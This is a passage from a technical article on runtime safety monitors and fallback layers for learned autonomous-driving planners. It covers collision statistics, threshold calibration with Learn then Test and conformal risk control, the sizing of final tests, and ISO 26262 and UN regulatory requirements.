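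- Did it obey stop signs, red lights and right of way, and stay on the drivable surface?
- Did it keep clear of the predicted positions of other road users?

If the trajectory failed any test, the layer generated alternatives that followed the lane while keeping a speed, keeping a distance or making an emergency stop. It tested these too, and the car drove the one closest to the planner's original among those that passed.

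| Simulated events per 1,000 miles | Planner alone | Planner with fallback layer |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Driving well behind the human's pace | 213.9 | 277.0 |

With the fallback layer, collisions fell by 95%, but the planner still had one about every 217 miles, compared with one every 11 miles without the layer. These counts include any approach within 5 centimetres of an obstacle or road boundary. The simulator replayed scenes stored as the output of a perception system, so road users that the system had missed would have been absent from the planner's input, the checks and the collision count. The 95% fall is therefore weak evidence about detector failures.

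On more than 150 miles of San Francisco streets, with safety drivers on board, the fallback layer controlled the car for about 7.9% of the driving time. Vitelli and colleagues also show a simulated failure. The rules allowed the planner to bring the car close to the lane boundary, which left the fallback too little room to keep a comfortable distance to the side when an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed.

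The hybrid planners of 2026 give the system more options to try before it brakes. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026), from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), combines the mainly learned planner FlowDrive\* with the rule-based PDM-Closed. At each time step both planners propose a trajectory, and a shared check rejects any proposal predicted to lead to an at-fault collision. *Mosaic* then scores the remaining proposals and picks the best, making an emergency stop only if the check rejects both. The score multiplies separate terms for collisions, road boundaries and driving direction, so a zero on any of these makes the total zero, however much progress the proposal makes.

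| 1,118 simulated scenarios with reacting traffic | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|
| FlowDrive\* as published | 20 |
| PDM-Closed as published | 20 |
| *Mosaic* without the shared check | 35 |
| *Mosaic* | 14 |

The rise to 35 shows how much the selection relies on the check. Both published planners contain their own collision checks, which Le Large and colleagues switched off inside *Mosaic*, so the rise does not show that selecting between planners makes driving worse. The improvement from 20 to 14 is only six collisions, so it is weak evidence that the combination is safer than either planner.

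FlowDrive\* failed the check in 0.29% of time steps and PDM-Closed in 0.30%. If their failures were independent, both would fail in about 1 or 2 of the 166,806 steps. Both failed in 141, about a hundred times as many, although one planner is learned and the other follows rules. Adding a second planner still reduced emergency stops from about 0.3% of steps to 0.08%.

The emergency stop doesn't have to pass the check, so even here the claim "every emitted trajectory passed the check" is false. During the stop, the car decelerates in a straight line, which could take it out of its lane on a bend.

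Torc, which plans to launch driverless trucks in 2027, is developing a similar design, a learned driving system with rule-based guardrails and arbitration. It says these ensure the model doesn't violate the basic rules of driving, but its account includes no rejection rates or collision figures to support this.

### Letting the monitor use learned outputs

Simple monitors often stop the car unnecessarily because they have so little information. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, try to reduce these stops without giving up a formal guarantee. They build on Perception Simplex, an earlier design in which a lidar-based detector watches for obstacles that the learned system has missed. For an obstacle at distance x, the detector is certain to find it if its height is at least

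kx + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. This gives a maximum speed at which the car can always stop in time. But the detector has no information about lanes, so the car may make a full stop for an obstacle beside its path.

Synergistic Simplex adds communication in both directions. When the monitor rejects an action, it sends the violated constraint to the planner, which can try again. The car takes the new action only if it passes the same test, and otherwise takes the safe action. The safety proof for this step assumes that any action that passes the test is safe, that the car always has a safe action available, and that taking it leads to a state where another one is available.

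In the other direction, the monitor uses the learned system's lane detection. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in the next lane, and ignores those further away. Whether a monitor may use a learned output depends on how that output relates to the obstacle detector that the monitor protects against:

| Learned output | Permitted? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
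| Neither output depends on the other, as with lane detection | Yes | A fault in obstacle detection alone cannot reach the monitor |
| The obstacle detector depends on it | No | One fault could disable both the detector and the monitor |
| It depends on the obstacle detector | Excluded | It would create a loop that the analysis does not cover |

Synergistic Simplex still guarantees that the car avoids a collision when obstacle detection is the only thing that fails. If lane detection fails too, it can be more dangerous than the older design, Perception Simplex. Suppose a lane fault causes a system failure with probability 0.2, and a missed obstacle causes one with probability 0.5 if the monitor doesn't intervene. Suppose also that a lane fault disables the monitor in Synergistic Simplex with probability 0.5. When both faults occur, the probability of system failure is 0.2 with Perception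 Simplex, 0.4 with Synergistic Simplex and 0.6 with no monitor.

Bansal and colleagues argue that the car needs correct lane detection anyway, much as it needs working brakes. That is reasonable for isolated faults, but in their test a single learned model, TransFuser++, produces both the obstacle detections and the lane estimates. A fault in a shared part of the model could corrupt both outputs even if neither depends on the other, and the guarantee wouldn't cover that case. The guarantee also assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles are stationary or moving away, so it wouldn't cover the oncoming car in the van scene.

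The simulated tests were small, with ten runs for each design and scene, no other traffic, and a deliberately missed obstacle. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the learned system alone hit it every time, and both monitored designs always stopped. When it was in the next lane, no design hit it, but Perception Simplex finished the route in 1 run of 10 and Synergistic Simplex in 7. In a separate test of the messages to the planner, the car finished 29 of 39 runs. These results are good evidence that lane information can prevent needless stops, but the tests never included a lane-detection fault, which is the main new risk.

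### What the car does after a rejection

Wrongly rejecting a safe trajectory can cause a crash if the car then brakes too hard. Suppose the car is travelling at 50 km/h when the filter rejects a safe trajectory, and another driver is following one second (about 14 metres) behind. That driver reacts after one second and then brakes at 6 m/s². If the car brakes at 4 m/s², the following driver needs a gap of about 6 metres and stops in time. If the car brakes at 8 m/s², the following driver needs about 18 metres and hits it at roughly 25 km/h.

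*Mosaic* raised its emergency braking from 4.05 to 8 m/s², which cuts the stopping distance at 50 km/h from 24 metres to 12. Harder braking helps when the danger is ahead, but it makes a false alarm more dangerous. *Certified Control* (2021) proposes a monitor that approves an action only if the controller supplies valid evidence for it. The paper notes that a bug in the controller can trigger an intervention when the action was safe, and that this is more problematic when interventions carry their own risks.

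**Continuing the last accepted plan** is the least abrupt option and suits a single rejection in the middle of a manoeuvre. However, the old plan does not reflect anything that has happened since it was accepted, and at 50 km/h the car travels 14 metres every second. If the filter rejected the new plan because a cyclist had just appeared, the old plan may well hit the cyclist too. The system should therefore check the rest of the old plan against current sensor data and limit how long the car may follow it.

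**Slowing** gives the planner time to find a better plan and is easier for drivers behind to handle. It works for doubtful cases, such as an obstacle that is probably in the next lane. But if the obstacle is in the car's own lane, releasing the throttle will not stop the car in time.

**Stopping in lane** needs the least planning. The traffic-jam system in Werling and colleagues' example does this when the driver fails to take over, and drivers in a slow queue expect other cars to stop. Stopping is much more dangerous on a fast road, at a junction or halfway round the van. The problem that triggers the stop may also affect braking. In another of their examples, a slippery road causes the system to start losing control of the steering. The system detects this and tries to stop, but the road is too slippery for it to brake quickly enough.

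**Pulling over** takes the car out of traffic, so it is usually the best outcome, but it is also the hardest fallback to verify. The car has to find a free space, check for cyclists beside it and steer across their path, possibly using the detector whose failure led to the rejection. The safety case has to treat this fallback as a second planner with its own collision rate.

Matching the fallback to the situation can help more than improving a single fallback. Suppose 90% of rejections come before the car leaves its lane, where stopping has a hazard of 0.0002. The other 10% come when the car is halfway round the van, where stopping has a hazard of 0.0082. The average is the 0.001 used throughout the example. If the car instead finishes the last accepted plan when it is halfway round, and doing so has a hazard of 0.0022, the average falls to 0.0004. The combined failure rate then falls by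 about 30% with no change to the planner or the filter. The earlier break-even formula still applies, using this lower average.

To estimate these hazards, engineers need detailed logs. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes logging each decision of a monitor with its inputs and software version, so that analysts can reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention. It also reports that when logs count failures without separating misses from false alarms, assessors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even if they try to be conservative. A log of fallbacks should also record where the car was and what was behind it.

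### A decision table

| Situation | Check and position | Fallback | What the safety case has to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developers want to keep the old collision claim | Filter on the planner's original pick | Stop where stopping is safe, otherwise finish the last accepted plan | How often the filter rejects, and the fallback's hazard in each situation |
| A re-ranker chooses, and the hazard fits a rule | Rule before ranking and again on the final trajectory | Try the next candidate that passes, then slow or stop | How often the rule's inputs are wrong |
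| The hazard is hard to put into a rule | Learned classifier before or during ranking, with basic rules on the final trajectory | Slow, then stop if the doubt remains | The classifier's sensitivity on this planner's unsafe outputs |
| The planner and the check share a detector | Simple check with its own sensor, on the final trajectory | Brake in lane | The speeds and obstacles for which the sensor is reliable, and how often both fail |
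| A simple check stops the car too often | Voting between sensors, or a learned input that does not depend on the monitored component | Slow in doubtful cases and brake in clear ones | That the sensors or learned outputs seldom fail together |
| A rejection could come halfway through a manoeuvre | Check before the manoeuvre starts that a safe fallback exists at every point | Finish the last accepted plan after checking it again, or stop if that is safer | That the fallback works from every position the check allows |

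## Setting the threshold and testing the combined system

A filter scores each trajectory, and the engineers have to decide which scores to reject. Suppose the score is an accurate estimate of the chance of a collision. Rejecting a pick replaces its risk with the fallback's, which is 0.1% in the running example. Rejecting a pick with a 0.5% chance of a collision therefore makes the car safer, while rejecting one with a 0.05% chance doubles the risk. The best threshold is h, the hazard of the fallback.

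Few classifiers produce scores that accurate. When scores are less accurate, the engineers can sort labelled picks by score and find the point where the share of unsafe picks falls to about h. That takes several thousand labelled picks near the threshold, because only about 1 in 1,000 of them is unsafe. The engineers can't then use the same picks to show that the threshold is safe unless they apply a correction.

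### Three sets of scenes and a frozen pair

The simplest way to avoid the correction is to keep three sets of scenes apart:

- Training scenes, for fitting the classifier.
- Tuning scenes, for choosing the threshold and other settings, such as the number of candidates or the margin.
- Test scenes, which nobody looks at until every setting is final.

The engineers should split the data by street and date rather than by frame. Two frames half a second apart show nearly the same scene, so if one is used to set the threshold, the other is hardly new test data.

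Before the final test, the engineers fix and record the versions of the planner and classifier, the threshold, the number of candidates, the fallback and the time limits. If any of these changes, the combined system needs a new test. In *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions*, Thind, Liang and colleagues (2026) apply the same rule to optimisation software. They would certify a solver again even if only the number of starting points changed, because that can alter its decisions.

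The final test has to run in closed loop, so that the car acts on each output and its actions affect the next scene. Logged frames are fine for tuning a filter, but they show only the situations the car got into before the filter was added. If a false alarm stops the car with its front half in the opposite lane, the planner has to continue from a position that may not be in any log. It may propose worse trajectories there, and the filter has to judge those too. Bensalem and colleagues recommend testing the whole system as well as analyzing the learned component, because the component analysis can miss risks that arise from interactions.

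The simulated traffic also has to react. Replayed traffic would drive straight into a car that stopped where the recorded car did not.

### What it costs to reuse the test scenes

If a system fails with probability r in each scene, the chance of no failures in N independent scenes is (1 − r)<sup>N</sup>, or about e<sup>−Nr</sup>. This falls to 5% when Nr is about 3. If the system has no failures in N scenes, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most 3/N. After 30,000 scenes without a failure, the bound is 1 in 10,000.

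Suppose the engineers try 20 thresholds on those scenes and keep one that had no failures. Each threshold could have passed by luck. To keep the total chance of a wrong conclusion at 5%, they can allow each threshold only a 0.25% chance, and e<sup>−Nr</sup> falls to 0.25% when Nr is about 6. The bound doubles to 6/N, or 1 in 5,000.

The true penalty is probably smaller, because neighbouring thresholds produce mostly the same decisions. It also grows slowly with the number of thresholds tried, so trying 1,000 would raise the bound only to about 10/N. The greater danger is attempts that nobody counted, such as an earlier classifier that the team abandoned after seeing its test results.

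With 60,000 scenes, the engineers can reach 1 in 10,000 in two ways. They can run all 20 thresholds on every scene and apply the correction, or they can use half the scenes to choose a threshold and the other half to test only that one. Splitting the scenes takes 630,000 simulated runs instead of 1.2 million, and it doesn't matter if the engineers lose count of their attempts on the first half.

### Learn then Test

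Some teams have too few labelled scenes to split. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, give a method for choosing a threshold and certifying it on the same data. For the planner it would work like this:

1. Before looking at the data, list the thresholds, the risk limit (here 1 collision in 10,000 scenes) and the acceptable chance of error (here 5%).
2. For each threshold, start from the assumption that its true collision rate is above the limit.
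3. Calculate a p-value, which here is the chance of seeing so few collisions if the rate were exactly at the limit.
4. Approve the thresholds whose p-values are small enough, allowing for the number of tests.
5. Deploy any approved threshold, for example the one that stops the car least often. If there are none, the method gives no threshold.

With at least 95% probability, all the approved thresholds meet the limit, so the engineers may choose any of them, even if they use the same data to choose.

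The allowance in step 4 can be the Bonferroni correction, already used for 20 thresholds. Fixed-sequence testing is often less demanding. The engineers put the thresholds in order beforehand, test each one in turn at the full 5%, and stop at the first that fails. They can approve a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the sequence passes, which has at most a 5% chance of happening.

| Collisions in 60,000 scenes | p-value | Bonferroni with 20 thresholds | Fixed sequence |
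|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0025 | Approve | Approve |
| 1 | 0.017 | Do not approve | Approve |
| 2 | 0.062 | Do not approve | Stop |

It is better to start with the threshold that looked safest on a separate portion of the data, because if the first threshold fails, the procedure ends without approving anything. The strictest filter may fail because it stops the car most often, and the stops themselves cause collisions. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a way to learn the testing order from a separate portion of the data.

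The choice of p-value formula also affects how many scenes the test needs. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) gives a simple formula, e<sup>−2m(α − Q)²</sup>, where m is the number of scenes, α is the limit and Q is the observed rate, when that rate is below the limit. For 30,000 scenes without a collision, the simple formula gives 0.9994, while the exact binomial calculation gives 0.05. The simple formula would need about 150 million scenes without a collision to reach 0.05. *Learn then Test* uses the exact calculation for pass-or-fail errors in classification, and an engineer dealing with rare collisions should use it too.

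### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, offer a simpler rule for losses that can only stay the same or fall as a setting becomes more conservative. The engineer records a loss between 0 and 1 for each of n scenes at each threshold, then picks the least conservative threshold for which

(total loss + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The added 1 stands for the next scene, whose loss is unknown and could be the worst possible. If that scene comes from the same source as the others, its expected loss is at most α.

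For the filter, the loss could be 1 when it accepts an unsafe pick and 0 otherwise. A stricter threshold can turn an acceptance into a rejection but never the reverse, so this loss qualifies if the engineer applies the filter to logged picks. With 30,000 scenes and a limit of 1 in 10,000, the rule lets the filter accept up to two unsafe picks, whereas a 95% bound allows none.

The rule is more lenient because its guarantee is weaker. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the expected loss is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new cases. If many teams each collected their own scenes and set a threshold, their average loss would stay within the limit, but one team's loss could exceed it. In a tumour-segmentation example with a 10% limit, the average miss rate over 1,000 random splits of the data was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14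 percentage points, so many splits must have exceeded 10%. A safety case is about one particular threshold, so the guarantee from Learn then Test suits it better.

Collisions don't qualify as a loss, because a stricter filter can turn a safe pass into a rear-end crash. The 2022 paper proves that when a loss can rise in this way, the rule can fail with an expected loss close to the maximum. The most conservative setting also has to meet the limit by itself, and *NL2RCtrl* (2026) repeats this condition when it applies the method to controllers. Here, a filter that rejects everything doesn't meet the limit, because the resulting stop leads to a collision 10 times in 10,000 uses.

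*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends the guarantee to losses that can rise. The expected loss may then exceed the limit by an amount that depends on how much the chosen threshold changes when one scene is added or removed. For 20 thresholds and 30,000 scenes, the most general bound allows an excess of about 1.4 percentage points, more than 100 times the planner's limit. Angelopoulos proves tighter bounds for special cases, but Learn then Test or a separate final test is more practical for rare collisions.

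### When the road differs from the test

All these guarantees assume that the test scenes come from the same distribution as the scenes on the road. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, put a number on departures from this. Let o be the share of use that falls outside the tested conditions. Nobody can test those conditions representatively, so they count every such use as a failure:

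failure rate ≤ tested bound × (1 − o) + o

In one example, a stop-sign detector is allowed to fail in at most 0.2% of cases. If 0.05% of its use is outside the tested conditions, the test has to show a failure rate of at most about 0.15%.

The same rule is much stricter for the planner. If even 1 pass in 10,000 takes place in untested conditions, no test result can support the old claim. The developers then have to keep the car out of those conditions, extend the test to cover them, or find evidence that the car doesn't always fail in them.

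### Averages that hide the chosen outputs

Suppose a strict filter accepts only 1% of picks, and 10% of those are unsafe. Unsafe picks that pass the filter then make up 0.1% of all decisions, but 10% of the manoeuvres the car carries out. According to *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026), conformal risk control certifies the average loss over all cases, not the risk among the selected ones.

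Xu, Guo and Wei (2025) point out in *Selective Conformal Risk Control* that selection can make the accepted cases differ from the calibration data. They therefore calibrate only on accepted cases, using a selection rule that treats calibration and new cases alike. Learn then Test can also certify the error rate among accepted cases, by measuring it only on the cases accepted at each threshold.

A re-ranker can open a wider gap, because it searches for high scores. Thind and colleagues studied a similar search in models of chemical plants. A learned model predicted whether an operating point would meet a production target, and an optimiser chose the cheapest point the model accepted. They added a conformal safety margin that was large enough for about 90% of random points but, in the worst case, for only 17% of the points the optimiser chose. In one plant, a methane reactor, the chosen point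 missed the target 48.8% of the time without a margin and 48.5% with one.

In almost every run, the margin worked better on random points that were just as close to the limit as the chosen ones, so closeness to the limit does not explain the difference. Thind and colleagues also prove that good coverage of random points does not guarantee any coverage of chosen ones. In their example, the possible decisions form a square, and the model's error grows from left to right. A margin can cover 99% of the square, but if the optimiser always picks a decision on the right-hand edge, none of its decisions are covered.

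Their remedy is to test the chosen decisions. They set the size of each candidate margin on one set of problems, chose the best candidate on a second set, and tested it unchanged on 300 more problems to certify a violation rate of at most 12%. Because they had 40 margins to certify, they divided the allowed 5% chance of error by 40 and approved a margin only if it had at most 19 violations in the 300 problems. On new problems, the 22 approved margins that they rechecked had violation rates of 5% or less, and the 8 rejected ones had rates of 13% to 20%.

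That is good evidence that the procedure works, though the target was 1,200 times looser than the planner's. Applying the procedure to the re-ranker means running the frozen planner and re-ranker together and labelling the trajectory the car drives in each scene.

An acceptable average can also hide a high collision rate in one kind of scene. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) warns that an overall guarantee can hold while a minority group exceeds the limit. If 1% of passes happen at night and the car collides in 1 in 200 of those, those collisions add only 0.00005 to the overall rate. The car could meet the overall limit of 1 in 10,000 while colliding at 50 times that rate at night.

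### Comparing the new system with the old one

To show that the classifier has made the car safer, the engineers run the old and new systems from the same starting positions in the same scenes. A failure is recovered if only the old system collides, and introduced if only the new one does. Scenes where both collide or neither does don't help decide which system is better.

Suppose the engineers count 12 recovered failures and 4 introduced ones. If the classifier made no difference to the failure rate, each of these 16 changes would be equally likely to be a recovered failure or an introduced one, like a coin toss. The chance of at least 12 heads in 16 tosses is 2,517 in 65,536, or about 0.04. This is a one-sided sign test, which the engineers have to choose in advance because the two-sided version gives about 0.08.

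The running example has too few collisions for this test. The planner alone collided 4 times in 100,000 passes, so even if the new system prevented all four collisions and introduced none, the p-value would be about 0.06. The engineers need several hundred thousand passes or a set of harder scenes.

Testing on too many difficult scenes can reverse the conclusion, however. Suppose half the test scenes are difficult but only 1% of real ones are. If all 12 recovered failures came from difficult scenes and all 4 introduced ones from ordinary scenes, then on the road the classifier would introduce about 33 failures for each one it recovered. The engineers therefore have to weight the counts by how common each kind of scene is on the road, as they do when measuring sensitivity.

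Even a convincing net gain doesn't make the four new collisions acceptable, just as DriveTTO's higher average didn't make its 41 new zero scores acceptable. The new collisions may be worse than the recovered ones, or harm different people. For example, the recovered collisions could be low-speed scrapes against parked vans, and the new ones rear-end crashes at 50 km/h.

For each introduced failure, the engineers can replay both runs and find the first decision that differed. The filter may have rejected a safe pick, the re-ranker may have chosen a bad one, the stop may have failed, or the simulator may have mislabelled a near miss. The engineers can also repeat the scene with small changes to the traffic to see whether the old planner sometimes collides there too. If all four failures have the same cause, such as stops just after the car leaves its lane, there are probably many more like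 them.

Fixing that cause creates a new pair, which needs its own final test. The scenes that revealed the cause are now tuning scenes, so the test needs fresh ones.

On the road, only one of the two runs happens. The engineers have to reconstruct the other from the monitor's logs, as Salako and Muhammad describe, and the result depends on the simulation model.

### How large the final test should be

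A good system can easily fail a test that requires 30,000 independent scenes without a failure. If the car's true failure rate is one in 50,000 scenes, five times better than required, it has only about a 55% chance of passing. A larger test that allows a few failures gives a good system a better chance of passing without making a bad one more likely to pass.

| Failures allowed | Scenes needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 50,000 | Chance of passing if it is 1 in 20,000 |
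|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 55% | 22% |
| 1 | 47,500 | 75% | 31% |
| 2 | 63,000 | 87% | 39% |
| 4 | 92,000 | 96% | 51% |

A system whose true failure rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 scenes has about a 5% chance of passing any one of these tests. As with the tests of sensitivity, the engineers have to choose a row before they start. They also have to report failed attempts, because the same system has a 14% chance of passing within three attempts if the developer repeats the test on fresh scenes after each failure.

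The last column shows that the chance of passing depends heavily on the margin of safety. A car that is twice as good as required still fails the largest of these tests about half the time, so the developers should aim well below the limit or plan for a much larger test.

### What the old evidence can contribute

The 100,000 old passes can't count towards the new total. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires the tests behind a reliability claim to use the same version of the software. The old passes can still give the assessor some confidence before the new test begins.

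*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) combines such confidence with road tests using conservative Bayesian inference, the approach already described for winter and summer driving. The assessor might state, "I am 80% confident that the rate is at most 1 in 50,000". The method uses the least favourable prior (a distribution over possible failure rates) that fits this statement.

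Write θ for the assessor's confidence, a for the rate in the statement and b for the limit to be shown. The least favourable prior puts probability θ on a rate of exactly a, and the rest on a rate just above b. After N scenes without a failure, the confidence that the rate is within the limit is at least

θe<sup>−Na</sup> / (θe<sup>−Na</sup> + (1 − θ)e<sup>−Nb</sup>)

With a at 1 in 50,000 and b at 1 in 10,000, the number of scenes needed for 95% confidence depends heavily on θ:

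| Confidence before the test | Scenes needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 50% | 36,800 |
| 60% | 31,700 |
| 80% | 19,500 |
| 90% | 9,300 |

An assessor who starts with less than about 63% confidence needs more scenes than the ordinary test does, because the method assumes the worst about everything the assessor hasn't stated. A single collision reduces the confidence to zero, because the least favourable prior puts the whole 80% on a failure rate of zero, which the collision has ruled out. To avoid this, the assessor has to state a lower limit for the failure rate as well.

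The old passes alone are not enough evidence for the 80%. They show only that the planner's failure rate is below about 1 in 11,000, which is far from 1 in 50,000. For a filter with a fallback, the engineer can use the failure-rate formula to combine the old passes with measurements of the filter's errors and the stop's hazard.

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) presents a way to estimate a classifier's error rate that accounts for how often each kind of input occurs, and suggests using such estimates as prior knowledge when assessing the whole system. These estimates must not use scenes from the final test, because those scenes would then count twice.

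More passed tests of the old system can't make up for a weak argument that the change is harmless. In the winter and summer example from Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, the benefit of accumulating old evidence levels off at a limit that depends on the assessor's stated beliefs. Salako and Muhammad cite related methods that carry evidence across changes to the vehicle itself by assuming the change was an improvement. An engineer may be able to defend that assumption before the new test for a filter with a safe stop, but for a re-ranker the paired comparison has to establish it.

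## Meeting the standards for road vehicles, aircraft and medical devices

By the end of the final test, the engineer has measured the filter's error rates, identified a hazard for the fallback and bounded how often the combined system fails. An assessor will also ask whether the work meets the standards for the product. For road vehicles, five documents each cover a different part of the problem.

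| Document | Scope | Example for the added filter |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2018) | Hazards from malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems | A memory error turns a rejection into an acceptance |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Hazards from a system that works as designed but not well enough | Low sun hides the oncoming car, and the filter accepts the pull-out |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Safety of AI components in road vehicles | The training data contain too few cyclists at dusk |
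| ISO/TS 5083 (2025) | Design, verification and validation of Level 3 and 4 driving systems | The car stops halfway round the van with no driver to take over |
| UL 4600 (first edition 2020) | Completeness of the whole safety case | Nobody wrote a claim about repeated switching between plans |

None of them sets a minimum sensitivity for a trajectory filter.

The distinction between ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 matters most here. If the filter misses 10% of unsafe picks, nothing in it has broken, so ISO 21448 covers those misses, as well as its false alarms. Under that standard, the engineer has to search for triggering conditions (the circumstances that expose such weaknesses), including ones nobody has thought of yet, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO 26262 applies when the filter crashes, runs late or receives corrupted data. It also requires its own safety-case argument,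 as MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024) notes, but that argument covers only malfunctions.

ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both standards to learned components. It covers insufficient outputs as well as systematic errors and random hardware errors. Much like AMLAS, it takes the engineer through requirements, data, training, testing and an assurance argument for the component. ISO/TS 5083 covers the whole driving system, so the fallback and its hazard belong there.

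UL 4600 concerns the safety case itself. *Assurance Through Safety Cases* (Beuse and Lieu, 2023) describes how Aurora adapted the standard. Beuse and Lieu write that it emphasises repeatable assessment of how thorough a safety case is, but deliberately excludes road tests of prototypes with a human supervisor. Aurora therefore had to write its own claims about hiring and training those supervisors. The safety case for driverless operation replaces these claims with others, such as the claim that the vehicle can bring itself to a safe state after a fault.

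During road trials of the new filter, a safety driver who expects the car to creep round a van may be slow to react when the filter makes it brake instead. The safety case for the trial therefore needs a claim about the driver as well as the filter.

UL 4600 also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show when a claim in the safety case may have become false. The filter's rejection rate is a good indicator. If the original claim about collisions still holds only because the filter rejects at most 1% of outputs, a 3% rejection rate over a month undermines the claim even if there were no crashes.

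### Giving the classifier the stricter requirement

ISO 26262 has a procedure called decomposition for engineers who hope to rely mostly on the filter for safety and relax the requirements on the planner.

The standard grades safety requirements from ASIL A, the least strict, to ASIL D. ASIL stands for Automotive Safety Integrity Level, and the grade depends on how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how well people can control it. Below ASIL A is QM, where ordinary quality management is enough. Suppose the requirement "the car must not enter the path of an oncoming vehicle" has grade D. The engineer can divide it between two components in three ways:

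| Stricter component | Other component |
|---|---|
| D | QM |
| C | A |
| B | B |

The engineer chooses ASIL D for the filter and QM for the planner. When one component performs a function and another guards it, ISO 26262 recommends giving the guard the higher grade because it is usually smaller and simpler, but a learned filter may be neither smaller nor simpler than the planner.

Decomposition requires each component to satisfy the original requirement by itself, so a filter that checks only for parked vehicles doesn't qualify. The engineer still has to integrate the two components and test them together at grade D, and the targets for random hardware failures do not change. Above all, the components must be sufficiently independent, meaning that no fault in one can cause the other to fail, and no single cause can make both fail, in a way that violates the requirement.

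The engineer has to support this with an analysis of dependent failures. For a typical car it might come out like this:

| Possible dependence | Evidence | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The planner overwrites the filter's memory or takes its computing time | Protected memory, reserved processing time, and tests with deliberate faults | Passes |
| A power or processor fault stops both | Separate supplies and processors, or a fallback that works without either | Passes with extra hardware |
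| The filter crashes and the car drives on unchecked | A timer that triggers the fallback when no verdict arrives | Passes |
| Both learned from the same wrong labels | A comparison of the data and labelling tools, and relabelled samples | Doubtful |
| Both use the same object detector | A trace of every input to the filter back to a sensor | Fails |

In the van scene, if the detector misses the oncoming car, the planner pulls out and the filter accepts the trajectory, even if the planner and filter run on separate processors and were developed by separate teams.

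The engineer can keep the shared detector, but then it lies outside the decomposition and has to meet grade D by itself. This moves the work from the planner to the detector, which is often harder to assure. Alternatively, the engineer can give the filter its own sensor and its own way of finding obstacles. The planner and filter then no longer share a detector, but the engineer still has to look for conditions, such as heavy spray, that blind both sensors.

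Showing that a learned filter meets grade D is also difficult because the software methods in ISO 26262 assume that engineers write code to implement a specification, then review it and measure how much of it the tests exercise. Tests can exercise every line of a neural network's code without showing much about what the network has learned. ISO/PAS 8800 addresses this gap, but the engineer still has to argue that the chosen measures are as strict as grade D requires.

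Even a successful decomposition doesn't allow the planner to choose bad trajectories more often, because the grades govern how rigorously engineers guard against malfunctions, while the planner's collision rate measures its performance. Any increase in the rate of bad trajectories has to be justified with the failure-rate formula.

The illustrative filter has a sensitivity of 90%, a false-alarm rate of 1% and a fallback hazard of 0.001. With this filter, the planner's own rate can rise to about 1 in 1,100, nearly nine times the old limit, while the combined rate stays at 1 in 10,000. If half of the planner's unsafe picks involve an object the shared detector missed, the filter accepts all of these and catches 90% of the rest, so its real sensitivity is 45%. The planner's rate can then rise only to about 1 in 6,100, or 1.6 times the old limit.

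ISO 26262 sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently independent". An assessor has to judge the analysis, and two competent assessors could disagree about how much the shared training data matters. Measurements of how often the planner and filter fail in the same scenes would give them firmer evidence, although the standard doesn't require them in this form.

### The UN rules in late 2026

These five documents are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. The United Nations has prepared two sets of rules that would make a safety case part of vehicle regulation.

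Its vehicle-standards forum voted for both on 24 June 2026. The binding one, draft Regulation No. 185, does not yet apply, although headlines such as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) could suggest that both do. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. The regulation enters into force at the end of that period, around 30 January 2027, unless more than one-fifth of the parties object. According to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026), the rules take effect in January 2027.

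The two sets of rules have the same technical content but differ in legal force. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the binding Regulation No. 185 is for places such as the EU, Japan and South Korea, where an authority approves a vehicle type before sale. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a non-binding template for a group that includes the United States, China and Canada. Both require the manufacturer to show through a safety case that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. An approval authority reviews the case under the binding regulation, and a designated assessor may do so under the template.

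The draft template sets no quantitative performance requirements and mandates no technology, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The engineer would therefore have to justify the limit of 1 collision in 10,000 passes, for example by comparing it with how often careful drivers collide when passing parked vehicles. A manufacturer can't meet the requirement just by showing that the filter improved the planner.

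Several provisions bear directly on an added filter:

- The draft requires that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". If a needless stop leads to a rear-end crash, the manufacturer has to explain why the filter did not cause it.
- Authorities examine whether the simulations are credible. Most evidence about a filter comes from simulation, including how other drivers react when the car stops.
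- Manufacturers must monitor the system in service and report safety-relevant events, so they will need logs of the filter's decisions.
- The duties reach suppliers and software developers, according to Mondaq's *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*. A supplier that offers only an accuracy figure for its filter leaves the manufacturer with a hole in the safety case.

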